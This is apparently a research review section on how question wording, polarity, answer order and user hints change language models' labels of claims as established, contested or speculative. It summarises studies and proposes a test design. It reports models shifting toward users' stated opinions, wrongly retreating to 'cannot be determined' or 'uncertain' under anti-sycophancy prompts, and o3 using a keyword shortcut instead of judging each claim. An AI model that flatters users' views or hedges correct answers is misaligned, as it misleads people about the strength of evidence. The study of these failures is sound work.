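Requiring every answer to be correct solves this problem when the right answers are known. In *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models*, Gu and Chen (2026) wrote 350 logic questions, each with four reformulations, and counted a model as consistent on a question only if it got all five versions right. GPT-5.4-mini answered 98.9% of the original questions correctly but was consistent on only 60.3%. Ordinary rewording was not the main cause, since the model got both the original and the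 reworded question right 98.7% of the time when the change was to the passive voice, compared with 72.4% when "if P then Q" became "if not Q then not P".

Their results also include a real case resembling the model that always says "contested". The allowed answers were "yes", "no" and "cannot be determined". On 250 questions about words like "all" and "some", GPT-5.4 chose "cannot be determined" 5 times without reasoning and 119 times at high reasoning effort. That answer was wrong every time, and the model's accuracy fell from 98% to 52%. If it had given that answer to all 250 questions, its score would have been perfect on a measure based only on agreement.

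## Whether these effects carry over to established-or-speculative labels

No published experiment seems to have asked language models both "Is it established that P?" and "Is it speculative that P?" about the same claims. Applying the results on true-or-false, moral and legal questions to these labels therefore takes some inference, though a few recent studies come close enough to this test that some inferences are safer than others.

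### The closest test of polarity

In *This Treatment Works, Right?*, Yun, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave eight models clinical trial abstracts and asked about the treatment in positive and negative forms, such as "Does X work for Y?" and "Does X not work for Y?". Both questions in a pair came with the same abstracts. The models wrote short answers with reasons, and a judge model classified each answer by the effect it reported: higher, lower, the same or uncertain.

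On average, the two answers in a pair agreed 72.0% of the time. When the models answered the positive question twice, agreement was 76.2%. Changing the polarity therefore added about 4 points of disagreement to the 24 points that appeared without any change in wording. The effect was larger in conversations where the user kept pressing the same view.

A difference of 4 points is small compared with the biases in the moral dilemmas. It probably helped keep the difference small that the models had the evidence in front of them, gave reasons and didn't have to start with "yes" or "no". The 4 points may still overstate the effect of polarity, because the baseline repeated the identical question instead of paraphrasing it. Some pairs also changed more than polarity. For example, "yes" can be the right answer both to "Are there scientific studies showing X is good for Y?" and to the same question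 with "harmful".

However, the study measured the direction of the evidence, not its strength. "One small trial found a benefit" and "The treatment clearly works" would count as agreeing, although the first suggests that the claim is speculative and the second that it is established.

### What is different about evidential labels

Unlike "true" and "false", evidential labels are roughly ordered by how much support a claim has, and the middle label is often correct. Wording that would change a model's answer from "true" to "false" may only change it from "established" to "contested". This error is smaller but harder to notice, because "contested" doesn't sound absurd.

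The correct label also depends on a standard of evidence. *Does Recursive Knowledge Construction Help Agents Verify Consensus Claims in Science?* (Ai, Wu and colleagues, 2026) introduces ProClaim-eval, a set of 718 claims built from five databases that experts maintain. Claims that one molecule binds to another needed at least two supporting publications, while claims that a protein regulates a gene needed at least five papers that agree. Three agreeing papers would be enough for a binding claim but not for a regulation claim.

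The correct label also depends on the date. In the same set, 121 of the binding claims appeared in a database's 2020 release, but its curators later rejected them. A model that learned mostly from older text could still give the label that was correct in 2020.

Ordinary claims often leave out a standard or a date. In *Cherry-pick Override* (Xu, 2026), one annotator read 20 claims from a fact-checking dataset and judged that 9 had no definite truth condition. Four lacked a time period, and four used a word such as "secure" or "life-saving" without a criterion.

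Many of the claims people ask about probably also lie near a boundary between labels. Researchers who write true-or-false tests choose questions with clear answers, but someone who asks whether a claim is established usually does so because the answer isn't obvious.

### Which earlier findings should transfer

The table gives predictions based on these differences. They are inferences, and nobody has tested them on evidential labels.

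| Effect found elsewhere | Should it affect evidential labels? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Pull toward "yes" or "no" | Probably, in an unknown direction | It appears in many subjects, but its direction varies with the model and the test |
| Position bias | Probably, and more than on general-knowledge tests | More claims lie near a boundary, where wording moves answers most |
| Option names that override definitions | Probably, at least in small models | "Established" and "speculative" have strong ordinary meanings |
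| Shifts toward the user's opinion | Probably | Some of the shift may be justified, since a user can know of research that the model doesn't |
| Contradictory answers to opposite questions | Only for complementary questions | "No" to both "established?" and "speculative?" can be correct |
| Reluctance to endorse an act | Probably not | Calling a claim established doesn't approve of anything |

Effects of the answer format are the most likely to carry over, because the same format can be used for any subject. The size of an effect is the least likely to carry over. For example, an 11-point lean toward "no" on moral stories is weak evidence of how large the lean would be on claims about nutrition.

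Polarity may also affect these labels less symmetrically than it affects a pair such as "sufficient" and "insufficient". Only "established" implies that a claim is true, so a model may check facts more when asked whether a claim is established than when asked whether it is speculative. Nguyen and Salim found something similar when users stated their confidence in a claim as a percentage and asked the model to confirm it. In the five largest models, accuracy on false claims was at least 73% when users stated confidence from 0% to 80%. When they stated 100% confidence, accuracy fell by between 18% and 48%, depending on the model. If "established" has the same effect as "100% confident", it could cause errors that "speculative" doesn't.

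### Whether models use the middle label

A model that avoids "contested" has to give contested claims another label, and the wording of the question could affect which one it chooses. Xu tested a similar problem with 285 fact-checking claims and four possible verdicts: supported, refuted, conflicting and not enough information. The dataset labeled 150 of the claims "conflicting". Each model received evidence that human annotators had collected, so it didn't need to recall or find any.

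One claim was that face masks cause hypoxia, a shortage of oxygen. The evidence refuted this for healthy people but included a caveat about prolonged use of N-95 masks by patients with lung disease. A panel of three models labeled the claim "refuted" with an average confidence of 0.96.

The table shows how often four newer models labeled a conflicting claim as supported or refuted. The detailed prompt listed four situations that count as conflicting and included an instruction not to choose a side in those cases, along with three worked examples. The neutral prompt contained only the label names and a short explanation of each.

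| Model | Detailed prompt | Neutral prompt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 29% | 63% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 30% | 64% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 48% | 63% |
| Mistral Small 4 | 21% | 59% |

So the models often chose a side even when the prompt discouraged it. With the detailed prompt, they also called 9% to 29% of the claims labeled as missing evidence supported or refuted, though there were only 35 such claims.

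A third prompt kept the definition of "conflicting" and the instruction not to choose a side, but dropped the list of situations and the examples. GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5 did about as well with this prompt as with the detailed one, so these two models seem able to follow a written definition. The two open-weight models did much worse without the examples.

Some of the increase under the neutral prompt may be reasonable. The dataset's "conflicting" label also covers cherry-picking, such as an accurate but misleading claim. Without the detailed prompt, a model has little basis for labeling such a claim "conflicting", since the word doesn't ordinarily mean that.

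The detailed prompt probably had a drawback too, in that it produced more false "conflicting" labels on one-sided evidence than the neutral prompt did. Xu concludes the opposite, but the reported figures don't seem to support that. GPT-5.6 Terra's rate of these labels was 9% with the detailed prompt, and the reported change under the neutral prompt is −9 points, which would bring it to zero. Across the four models, the detailed prompt seems to have added 2 to 15 points.

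People don't agree well on the middle label either. Two reviewers examined 20 claims and judged whether each conflict should stand. One kept three and the other kept two, with no overlap. Xu therefore treats all the error rates as disagreement with the dataset, not as confirmed mistakes.

Two of the four models could often identify the conflict when Xu asked them, in a new prompt, to decide whether the evidence contained material on both sides and to quote some of each. GPT-5.6 Terra found both sides in 29 of the 44 conflicting claims on which it had taken a side, and Claude Sonnet 5 did so in 28 of 45. On one-sided claims that they had labeled correctly, they reported both sides only 7.5% and 11.6% of the time, respectively. The other two models failed Xu's reliability checks for this method.

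This is some evidence against the view that models have no judgment to report, at least when the evidence is in the prompt. The first answer seems to have left out information that the model could extract. But the second question brought up conflict, so the second answer doesn't show that the model had already detected the conflict when it gave its verdict.

Ghafoor, Manzoor and Hou (2026), in *Beyond Verdicts*, also found that instructions can change verdicts substantially. They gave models 84 false claims, each with the real study it misrepresents, and let them answer "correct", "incorrect" or "not enough information". With the full study in the prompt, GPT-5 called 33% of the claims incorrect after short instructions and 75% after detailed ones. The test included no true claims, so it can't show whether the detailed instructions would also have made GPT-5 reject those.

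Repeating the question wouldn't have exposed another model's errors in that study. With the detailed instructions, Claude Opus 4.7 gave each claim the same verdict in all three runs, but it called fewer than half of the claims incorrect.

### What models do when they don't know

Every claim in ProClaim-eval is either supported or refuted according to the databases, but a model may answer "uncertain", which counts as declining to answer. The table shows that two models did this at different rates when they had no access to papers.

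| Subject of the claims | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Easy claims removed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interactions between proteins | 26% | 26% | No |
| Molecules that bind to receptors | 25% | 21% | No |
| Gene regulation | 66% | 56% | Yes |
| Excited states of atomic nuclei | 95% | 7% | Yes |
| Planets around other stars | 89% | 3% | Yes |

As the last column shows, Ai and colleagues had filtered three of the subjects by removing claims that a language model could already answer correctly without papers. The remaining claims are unusually hard, so Sonnet would probably decline less than 95% of the time on an ordinary set of claims about nuclei. If Sonnet did the filtering, removing the claims it answered correctly would also have exaggerated its difference from Gemini. In the two unfiltered subjects, the models declined about equally often.

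Gemini agreed with the database on only 31% of the 85 claims about nuclei, although 77 of them were supported. Even if it got every refuted claim wrong, it must have denied about 45 of the 77 supported ones. Calling every claim supported would have been right 91% of the time.

Since "uncertain" was never the correct answer, these figures measure what models do when they don't know the answer, not whether they recognize an open question. They still matter for evidential labels, which give a model no way to decline. A model like Sonnet may choose "speculative" instead, and a model like Gemini may deny that the claim is established.

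A quick search of the literature didn't solve this. When Sonnet received five abstracts for each claim about nuclei, it declined only 32% of the time but agreed with the database on just 13%, so it was wrong on about 55%. Before, it had been wrong on almost none. Ai and colleagues found that, in two of the biology subjects, models given a few abstracts called too many claims refuted because they treated a failure to find support as evidence against the claim. For many such claims, "not established on this evidence" would have been a better answer than "false".

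### A hedged finding is a different claim

Users often copy a finding from a paper, where it may be worded cautiously. In *Generics in science communication*, Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026) studied how such wording affects readers by writing 18 findings from psychology and medicine in three ways. The generic version was a plain present-tense statement, such as "Statins reduce the risk of major adverse cardiovascular events." Another version used the past tense, and a hedged version added "might" or "the study suggests that". They then had 432 people, ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1 rate the findings on five-point scales.

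Across all groups, hedged findings scored 0.14 points lower for credibility than generic ones, and past-tense findings scored 0.05 points higher. The differences between groups were much larger. ChatGPT-5 rated generic findings 1.05 points more credible than laypeople did, and DeepSeek 0.69 points more. Psychologists and biomedical researchers rated them slightly less credible than laypeople did. Hedging did not clearly affect the models' credibility ratings differently from laypeople's.

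The three versions differ in meaning, so these results don't show that the models were inconsistent. "Statins might reduce the risk" allows for the possibility that they don't. One good trial could establish that a drug might work without establishing that it does. "Statins reduced the risk" can describe the result of one study, and it stays true even if later studies find no effect. A test that counted different labels for these sentences as a framing effect would penalize a model for reading them correctly.

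The direction of the change is odd, though, because a hedged claim says less than a generic one and should be at least as easy to believe. The raters may have treated "might" as a sign of weak evidence, or taken "credible" to mean "convincing". If models also treat "might" as a sign of weak evidence when they label claims, they could call "X might cause Y" speculative even when researchers have established the possibility.

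Models can also make a claim stronger by rewording it themselves. Peters and colleagues asked which wording would best report a statistically significant finding with a medium effect. Among the human participants, 64% preferred "this study suggests" and 6% preferred the unhedged generic version, but ChatGPT-5 chose the generic version 52% of the time. If a model drops the hedge while summarizing a paper and then labels its own summary, it is labeling a stronger claim than the one in the paper.

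### Tests against expert confidence scales

IPCC reports contain thousands of claims that experts have labeled with a confidence level, from very low to very high, based on the evidence and how far experts agree. Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2023), in *ClimateX*, collected 8,094 sentences from these reports, removed the confidence levels and asked models to restore them by choosing low, medium, high or very high. On a test set of 300 sentences, GPT-4 was right 44% of the time, or 47% when the prompt included four examples. Three people without expertise in climate science averaged 36%, and always answering "high" would have scored 33%.

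Lacombe and colleagues emphasize the models' overconfidence about findings with low or medium confidence, but GPT-4 was also underconfident about the strongest findings. A wrong answer about a low-confidence finding can only be too high, because "low" is the lowest label. Without examples, GPT-4 chose "medium" or "high" for 283 of the 300 sentences and "low" for only three.

GPT-4's answers clustered near the middle of the scale, while Xu's models avoided "conflicting". This is probably because "medium" is a safe guess when a model is uncertain, while "conflicting" is a specific claim about the evidence. A model may overuse "contested" if it treats the label as a midpoint, or underuse it if it treats the label as a report of disagreement.

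Newer models did only slightly better from memory. In *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth, 2025), Gemini 2.5 Pro restored 48.7% of the confidence levels without web search and 89.3% with it. The paper concludes that access to evidence matters more than reasoning. But the sentences come from public reports that print the confidence level right after each one, so a search could have found the answer itself. The paper doesn't describe any step to prevent this.

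The paper also reports that longer reasoning makes models worse at this task. Gemini 2.5 Flash was right 41.7% of the time with no reasoning, 45.0% with a little, 35.7% with a medium amount and 41.7% with the maximum. With 300 sentences, each figure has a margin of error of about 6 points, so this is weak evidence that longer reasoning lowers accuracy. Accuracy also fell from 66.9% to 62.4% with reasoning turned on in a separate test about substances. An international cancer agency had classified these substances by how strong the evidence is that they cause cancer.

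Lacombe and colleagues mention the effect of wording only once in the 2025 paper. They tried different prompts and found the results "largely unchanged", but they don't give the prompts or any figures. If they compared only overall accuracy, many individual labels could still have changed.

The wording of the claims partly revealed the correct labels. OpenAI's o3 wrote a short program that searched for words such as "suggest" and "very likely" instead of labeling all the sentences one by one. The program was right 40.7% of the time without assessing any evidence. A small classifier trained on the other sentences reached 53.7%, better than any of the large models without search. A model that seems to judge evidence may partly be responding to how cautiously the claims are worded.

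In medicine, the GRADE system rates the certainty of evidence as high, moderate, low or very low. Nobody seems to have published a test of whether question wording changes how well models match GRADE ratings. In *The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations*, Tayebi Arasteh (2026) tested 22 open-weight models on 20,611 clinical claims, using a similar four-level scale that combines several other sources. The grades the models stated were no better than chance, but a simple classifier could partly predict the correct grade from their internal activity, with a median score of 71.8, where 50 is chance.

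Most of the signal came from the wording of the claims, and it didn't carry over to other medical topics or grading systems. The classifier had also learned the grading scheme from thousands of examples. The result may therefore not reflect an unexpressed judgment in the models, though it looks like one.

The grades are a further difficulty. About 96% of the claims report the result of a single trial, and their grades depend on how rigorous that trial was compared with others in the collection, which is hard to judge from a one-sentence summary. Of the 513 claims graded "high", 396 are false, nearly all because a later trial overturned a standard medical practice. Tayebi Arasteh kept the grades these practices seemed to deserve before they were overturned, so a model that gave a lower grade because of the later trial would have been marked wrong.

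## How to test and ask for a label that depends on the claim

One experiment could distinguish between the four explanations for why a model's evidential label changes with the wording. An experimenter would ask about the same claims in many versions, varying the polarity, the answer options and any hints independently, to see which variations change the label. Some evidence already supports the remedies for these biases, but nearly all of it comes from other kinds of question.

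### An experiment with 60 claims

The experiment needs 60 claims that experts have labeled: 20 established, 20 contested and 20 speculative. At least two experts should label each claim independently, since people often disagree about the middle label. Each claim should be a plain present-tense statement, because words such as "suggest" are clues to its status. Half the claims in each group should be widely discussed and half obscure, and the experimenter should sort them this way before seeing any answers.

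The prompt first gives a date and a standard, such as agreement among several independent studies. It then asks one of the two complementary main questions: "Is the evidence sufficient to call this claim established?" or "Is the evidence insufficient to call this claim established?" "Insufficient" is better than "not sufficient" because a "yes" to a question containing "not" is often ambiguous.

| What varies | Versions | Number |
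|---|---|---|
| Polarity | "Sufficient" or "insufficient" | 2 |
| Option order | Affirmative answer first or last | 2 |
| Answer labels | "Yes" and "no", or "A" and "B" | 2 |
| Hint | None, or "I'm convinced that the evidence is sufficient" | 2 |
| Paraphrase | Five versions of the pair, such as "strong enough" and "too weak" | 5 |

These combine into 80 prompts for each claim and 4,800 in total, or 14,400 if the experimenter sends each prompt three times.

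The meaning of the answer letters and the direction of the hint can also vary between claims without adding prompts. "A" should mean "yes" for half of the 300 combinations of claim and paraphrase and "no" for the rest, so that a preference for one letter cancels out. The hint should favor "sufficient" for half the claims in each group and "insufficient" for the other half. If every hint favored "sufficient", a model that follows hints would look the same as one that answers "sufficient" more often when any sentence is added.

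Both contested and speculative claims have insufficient evidence, so the main questions can't tell them apart. Three smaller conditions fill this gap:

- The model answers "Is it established that P?" and "Is it speculative that P?"
- It describes the state of the evidence in its own words, with and without the hint.
- It rates the strength of the evidence on a scale, once with high numbers meaning strong evidence and once with high numbers meaning weak evidence.

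With five paraphrases and three repeats, each condition adds 1,800 prompts. The total of 19,800 is about a third of what Huang collected for a typical model configuration.

### What each explanation predicts

The table shows what should happen if each explanation were the only one at work.

| Change or comparison | The wordings ask different questions | The answer format distorts the label | The model follows suggestions | The model has no settled judgment |
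|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Sufficient?" to "insufficient?" | Answers reverse, as they should | Same word both times | Affirms both, even with letters | Contradictions on obscure claims |
| "Established?" to "speculative?" | "No" to both, but only for contested claims | Same word both times, whatever the status | "Yes" to both | Unstable answers on obscure claims |
| Reversed options, or letters instead of words | No effect | The bias changes size or direction | No effect | No consistent effect |
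| Hint added | No effect | No effect | Shift toward the hint in every format | Shift mostly on obscure claims |
| Paraphrase | No effect | Little effect | Little effect | More changes than repeats produce |
| Free text compared with balanced answers | They agree | They agree | They agree if there is no hint | They disagree on obscure claims |

Contradictory answers to the "sufficient" and "insufficient" questions would count against the view that answers differ only because the questions mean different things. So would frequently answering "no" to both "established" and "speculative" for claims that aren't contested. Suppose a model says that 80% of contested claims and 30% of established claims are neither established nor speculative. Those answers are correct for the contested claims, but a difference in meaning can't explain them for the established ones.

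If a model's bias stayed the same size with letters as answers and with the options in either order, it would probably come from the verdict itself or the content of the question rather than the answer format.

The suggestion account would lose support if hints moved labels away from the suggested side as often as toward it. A consistent shift toward the hint would support the account, but wouldn't show whether the model was flattering the user or treating the hint as evidence. An experimenter could test this by checking whether labels shift more when the hint comes from a specialist than when it comes from a stranger.

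The view that models have no settled judgment is the hardest to test, because a model that judges the evidence to be balanced also changes its answer easily. The experimenter can compare obscure and familiar claims that received similar average ratings. If the model's labels are no less stable for the obscure claims, that is evidence against the view. It is further evidence against the view if the model's labels for obscure claims match the experts' labels, since a model that called every unfamiliar claim speculative would get the ten obscure established claims wrong.

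If the answers about obscure claims are unstable, the experimenter could add the relevant abstracts to the prompt and ask again. If the answers then become stable, that would suggest missing knowledge caused the instability. If they stay unstable, the model probably can't assess the evidence even when it has it.

Several of these patterns will probably appear together, so the useful result is the size of each effect in each model.

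### Avoiding false results

The number of claims limits the experiment's precision more than the number of replies does. Suppose the bias varies between claims with a standard deviation of 0.3. The margin of error is then about 0.08 for the average over 60 claims and about 0.13 for the average over the 20 contested claims, however many times the experimenter repeats each prompt. Huang's main analysis used only 18 dilemmas, and simulations suggested that its 95% intervals contained the true value only about 90% of the time.

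A strict scoring program can also discard answers it should keep. On Huang's yes/no questions, the program rejected about a third of the replies from Claude Sonnet 4.6 at maximum reasoning effort. All but one of the 2,400 rejected replies contained a readable answer, which the model had put in bold with a period. Rejections were more common on dilemmas where the model was close to undecided. An experimenter who dropped these replies would lose many of the answers that wording affects most.

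Changes in the model over time are another risk. Huang resent some prompts unchanged days or weeks later. Two Claude models gave the same answer 97.5% and 98.8% of the time, but GPT-5.6 Luna did so only 85.6% of the time. If the experimenter asked all the "sufficient" questions one week and all the "insufficient" questions the next, a change in the model could look like an effect of polarity. Sending the versions in random order prevents this.

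The experimenter should also send prompts directly to the model's programming interface. Huang found that the command-line version of Claude added about 17,800 characters of software-engineering instructions to every question by default.

### What each remedy fixes

The remedies address different biases, and some make another problem worse.

| Remedy | What it removes | What it leaves | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
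| Free-text answer, labeled by a second model | Pull of answer words, letters and option order | Effects of hints, gaps in knowledge | A second model call, and checks on that model's labels |
| Rewriting a statement as a question | Much of the pull of the user's opinion | Format biases, and hints that are already in a question | A longer reply or an extra call, and possible loss of evidence from the user |
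| Instruction not to be sycophantic | Some of the pull of the user's opinion, in some models | The rest of that pull, format biases | Almost nothing to run, but more "uncertain" answers |
| Reasoning about the opposite hint | Most of the pull of the user's opinion, in most models | Format biases | A long prompt with examples, and a longer reply |
| Averaging over balanced wordings | Word, letter and position biases, and verdict attachment | Any hint that appears in every version | Eight or more calls for each claim |
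| Graded ratings | Pull of "yes" and "no" | The choice of cutoffs between labels | Several calls for each claim |
| Correcting for a measured answer prior | A constant lean toward one answer | Leans that vary with the claim, effects of hints | Little computing, but access to the model's probabilities |

None of these can supply a judgment that the model doesn't have.

### Letting the model answer in its own words

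The free-text method has the strongest evidence for dealing with biases in the answer format. Huang asked models what they would do in each moral dilemma and told them not to answer with "yes", "no" or a letter. A second model then recorded which of the two actions each answer chose, or "no clear commitment".

Two such judges, one from the Claude family and one from the GPT family, agreed on 99.3% of the answers that both scored. In all 159 disagreements, one judge recorded a choice and the other recorded none. Reversing the order of a judge's options changed none of 2,257 recorded choices. The choices also largely agreed with the models' graded ratings.

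Agreement will probably be lower for evidential labels, because each dilemma has two distinct courses of action, while an answer such as "early studies are promising but inconsistent" could mean contested or speculative. Even in the dilemmas, the judges had trouble with vague answers. In a separate check of 120 answers, chosen mainly because they were hard to classify, Huang agreed with one judge only 88% of the time, and with the other only 78%, about whether the model had committed.

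The second model needs written definitions of the labels. It should see the answer but not the original question, because the question's wording could influence the label.

Many users still need a fixed label. A reader can't sort forty free-text paragraphs by status, and a program that selects claims for expert review needs a category. The forced choice should come after the model has described the evidence, and "no clear commitment" should remain a possible result. In about 97.5% of the free-text answers to the dilemmas, both judges found a clear choice, so this category may stay small for familiar claims, though it could be much larger for obscure ones.

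The answer "several trials found an effect and several didn't" describes a contested claim. "I'm not sure what research exists on this" should be labelled "no clear commitment" instead, because it doesn't describe the evidence at all. A person should check any claim that gets this second kind of answer.

Suppose you ask a model to label 40 claims, and it labels 12 established, 8 contested and 15 speculative but gives no clear label for the other 5. If a program records those 5 as speculative because the answers sound uncertain, the speculative count rises from 15 to 20. A reader would then think that half of the claims have little evidence behind them, although the model labeled only 15 of the 40 speculative.

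### Turning a statement into a question

Dubois and colleagues found less sycophancy in replies to questions than to statements, and used that result to design a remedy. In the one-step version, the model restates the user's message as a question and then answers it. For example, "I believe couples with the same mother tongue have stronger bonds" becomes "Do couples with the same mother tongue have stronger bonds?" In the two-step version, one model writes the question and another answers it.

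They compared both versions with an instruction to respond "without being sycophantic" and with a control prompt that had similar steps but no remedy. In the table of their estimates, lower numbers mean less sycophancy. The last column converts each estimate into the odds, relative to the control, that a reply scores above any given level of sycophancy.

| Prompt | Estimate | Odds relative to control |
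|---|---|---|
| Control | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| Instruction not to be sycophantic | 0.51 | 0.54 |
| One-step rewriting | 0.16 | 0.38 |
| Two-step rewriting | −0.55 | 0.19 |

Both kinds of rewriting worked clearly better than the instruction. The two-step version may work better because the answering model never receives the user's opinion. Changing "I believe" to "the user believes" helped only a little, less than the instruction did.

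These scores measure the tone of a reply, not its verdict. In a post about the study, Dubois and colleagues leave prompts with a factually correct answer to future work, so it is unclear whether rewriting would make evidential labels more accurate.

Rewriting also has two weaknesses. The prompt that Dubois and colleagues used leaves questions unchanged, so "Isn't it still speculative that P?" would keep its hint. A better rewriter would turn every message into the same neutral question about the evidence, but nobody seems to have tested one. Rewriting can also delete evidence. If a user writes "Five large experiments have now found this effect, so it's established", the rewritten question should mention the experiments even if it drops the user's conclusion.

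A plain instruction is easier to use but less reliable. Bhalla and Gligorić found that telling models not to be sycophantic made some of them more sycophantic, and that it helped least when the user sounded certain. They had more success with a prompt that made the model work out what it would answer if the user had suggested the opposite. This brought the sycophancy score close to zero in most of the six models, but Claude Haiku 4.5 still tended to move against the user's hints, as it had without the prompt.

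The longer method had other advantages in their comparison, however. It included ten worked examples and five steps of reasoning, while the models that received only the instruction had to answer in a single word. Some of the improvement may come from the examples or the reasoning rather than from considering the opposite hint.

Instructions of this kind can also make a model too cautious. *Evaluating Sycophancy in Chinese Large Language Models on Factual Questions* (2026) tested three Chinese models on questions where the user stated an incorrect belief. An instruction against sycophancy reduced the rate at which the belief made correct answers incorrect by up to 6.5 percentage points. But with reasoning off, it also made about a fifth of DeepSeek's and Doubao's correct answers uncertain. Such an instruction could likewise make a model change the label "established" to "contested" or "speculative",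 and a reader might mistake this for careful judgment.

### Averages, ratings and corrections

Averaging over balanced wordings cancels a bias that pushes equally hard in opposite directions. The average still shows which side the model favors, but it can make a clear view look like indecision. Under Huang's equation for how answers depend on stance, a model with a moderate lean toward "sufficient" (θ and *s* both 0.3) would choose "sufficient" 73% of the time if the wording had no effect. If the wording had a strong effect (*m* = 0.9), the model would choose "sufficient" 98% of the time in one version and 12% in the other. The average is 55%, which an analyst could easily read as "contested". Analysts should therefore report the spread between the versions along with the average.

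The method also requires complementary questions, so it doesn't work for "Is it established?" and "Is it speculative?"

Asking for a rating avoids the words "yes" and "no", and in Huang's experiments ratings changed much less with the wording than yes/no answers did. Nearly half of the variation in ratings between versions of the question came from how it described the judgment, such as whether it asked what was "acceptable" or "right". Another fifth came from whether high numbers meant approval or disapproval, and only 2% to 3% came from the choice between a 10-point and a 100-point scale. On a limited budget, the wording and the direction of the scale are the most useful things to vary.

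A contested claim and a speculative one could both get a 4 out of 10, so one rating isn't enough to choose an evidential label. Two ratings could separate them, one for how much evidence exists and one for how much the studies agree. The user still has to pick the cutoffs, and a model can give stable ratings that are wrong.

The oldest of these remedies is to measure a model's bias toward each answer and correct for it. Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) did a version of this with GPT-2 and GPT-3 in *Calibrate Before Use*. They replaced the text to be classified with something meaningless, such as "N/A". In one prompt for classifying film reviews as positive or negative, GPT-3 gave "N/A" a 61.8% probability of being positive, when it should have given 50%.

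The correction divides each answer's probability by its probability for the meaningless text, then rescales the results to add up to 1. If the model gives a real review a 60% probability of being positive, "positive" gets 0.60/0.618 = 0.97 and "negative" gets 0.40/0.382 = 1.05. After rescaling, "positive" has 48%, so the verdict changes to "negative". The correction raised average accuracy by as much as 30 percentage points.

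Some of the bias that Zhao and colleagues found came from how common the answer words are. On a test with 14 equally frequent categories, GPT-3 chose "book" 11 times as often as "artist". A model could similarly favor "established" or "speculative", depending on which word is more common in its training data.

The correction is risky for evidential labels because the meaningless question may have a correct answer. If someone asks "Is it established that N/A?", "no" is a reasonable answer. Suppose a model answers "no" to this question with 90% probability, and answers "yes" with 20% probability when asked whether a real claim is established. The correction would raise that 20% to 69%, changing a sensible "no" to a "yes".

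*Batch Calibration* (2023) describes a related failure on tasks that compare two pieces of text. When "N/A" replaces both texts, the model tends to say that one follows from the other because they are identical. A prompt that pairs a claim with a study could have the same problem. Bhatt and Ivanova found that a similar correction often overcorrected on yes/no questions.

### Asking about preference ratings and sycophancy

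Someone who wants to ask only once about the running example could write: "How well does published research support the claim that training on human preference ratings makes language models more sycophantic? Describe how much evidence there is and whether the studies agree." This wording doesn't call the claim "established" or "speculative" or hint at an expected answer, and it asks for a description of the evidence that the user can check.

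An analyst who needs a label could define "established", "contested" and "speculative" in the prompt, add "can't tell" as a fourth option, and have the model describe the evidence before choosing. Four versions of the list, each starting with a different option, put every option in every position once. Combining these with three paraphrases gives 12 questions. The results might look like this (the numbers are invented):

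| First option in the list | Established | Contested | Speculative | Can't tell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Established | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Contested | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Speculative | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Can't tell | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 7 | 4 | 0 | 1 |

The analyst could report "Established in 7 of 12 wordings, contested in 4, can't tell in 1", along with the model's name and the date. The table also shows a likely position bias, because the model chose "established" or "contested" every time that label came first. Dropping only the lists that start with "contested" would be a mistake, as it would leave "established" with 7 of 9 answers. In the six lists that start with neither label, "established" gets 4 answers, so it is still the most common answer, but the support for it is weaker than the total suggests.

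With five claims from each of forty papers, this procedure takes 2,400 questions. To save money, the analyst could first ask about each claim twice, with different paraphrases and opposite option orders, and ask the remaining questions only when the two labels differ. This would miss some unstable labels, so the analyst should also run all 12 questions on a random sample of the claims whose first two labels matched.
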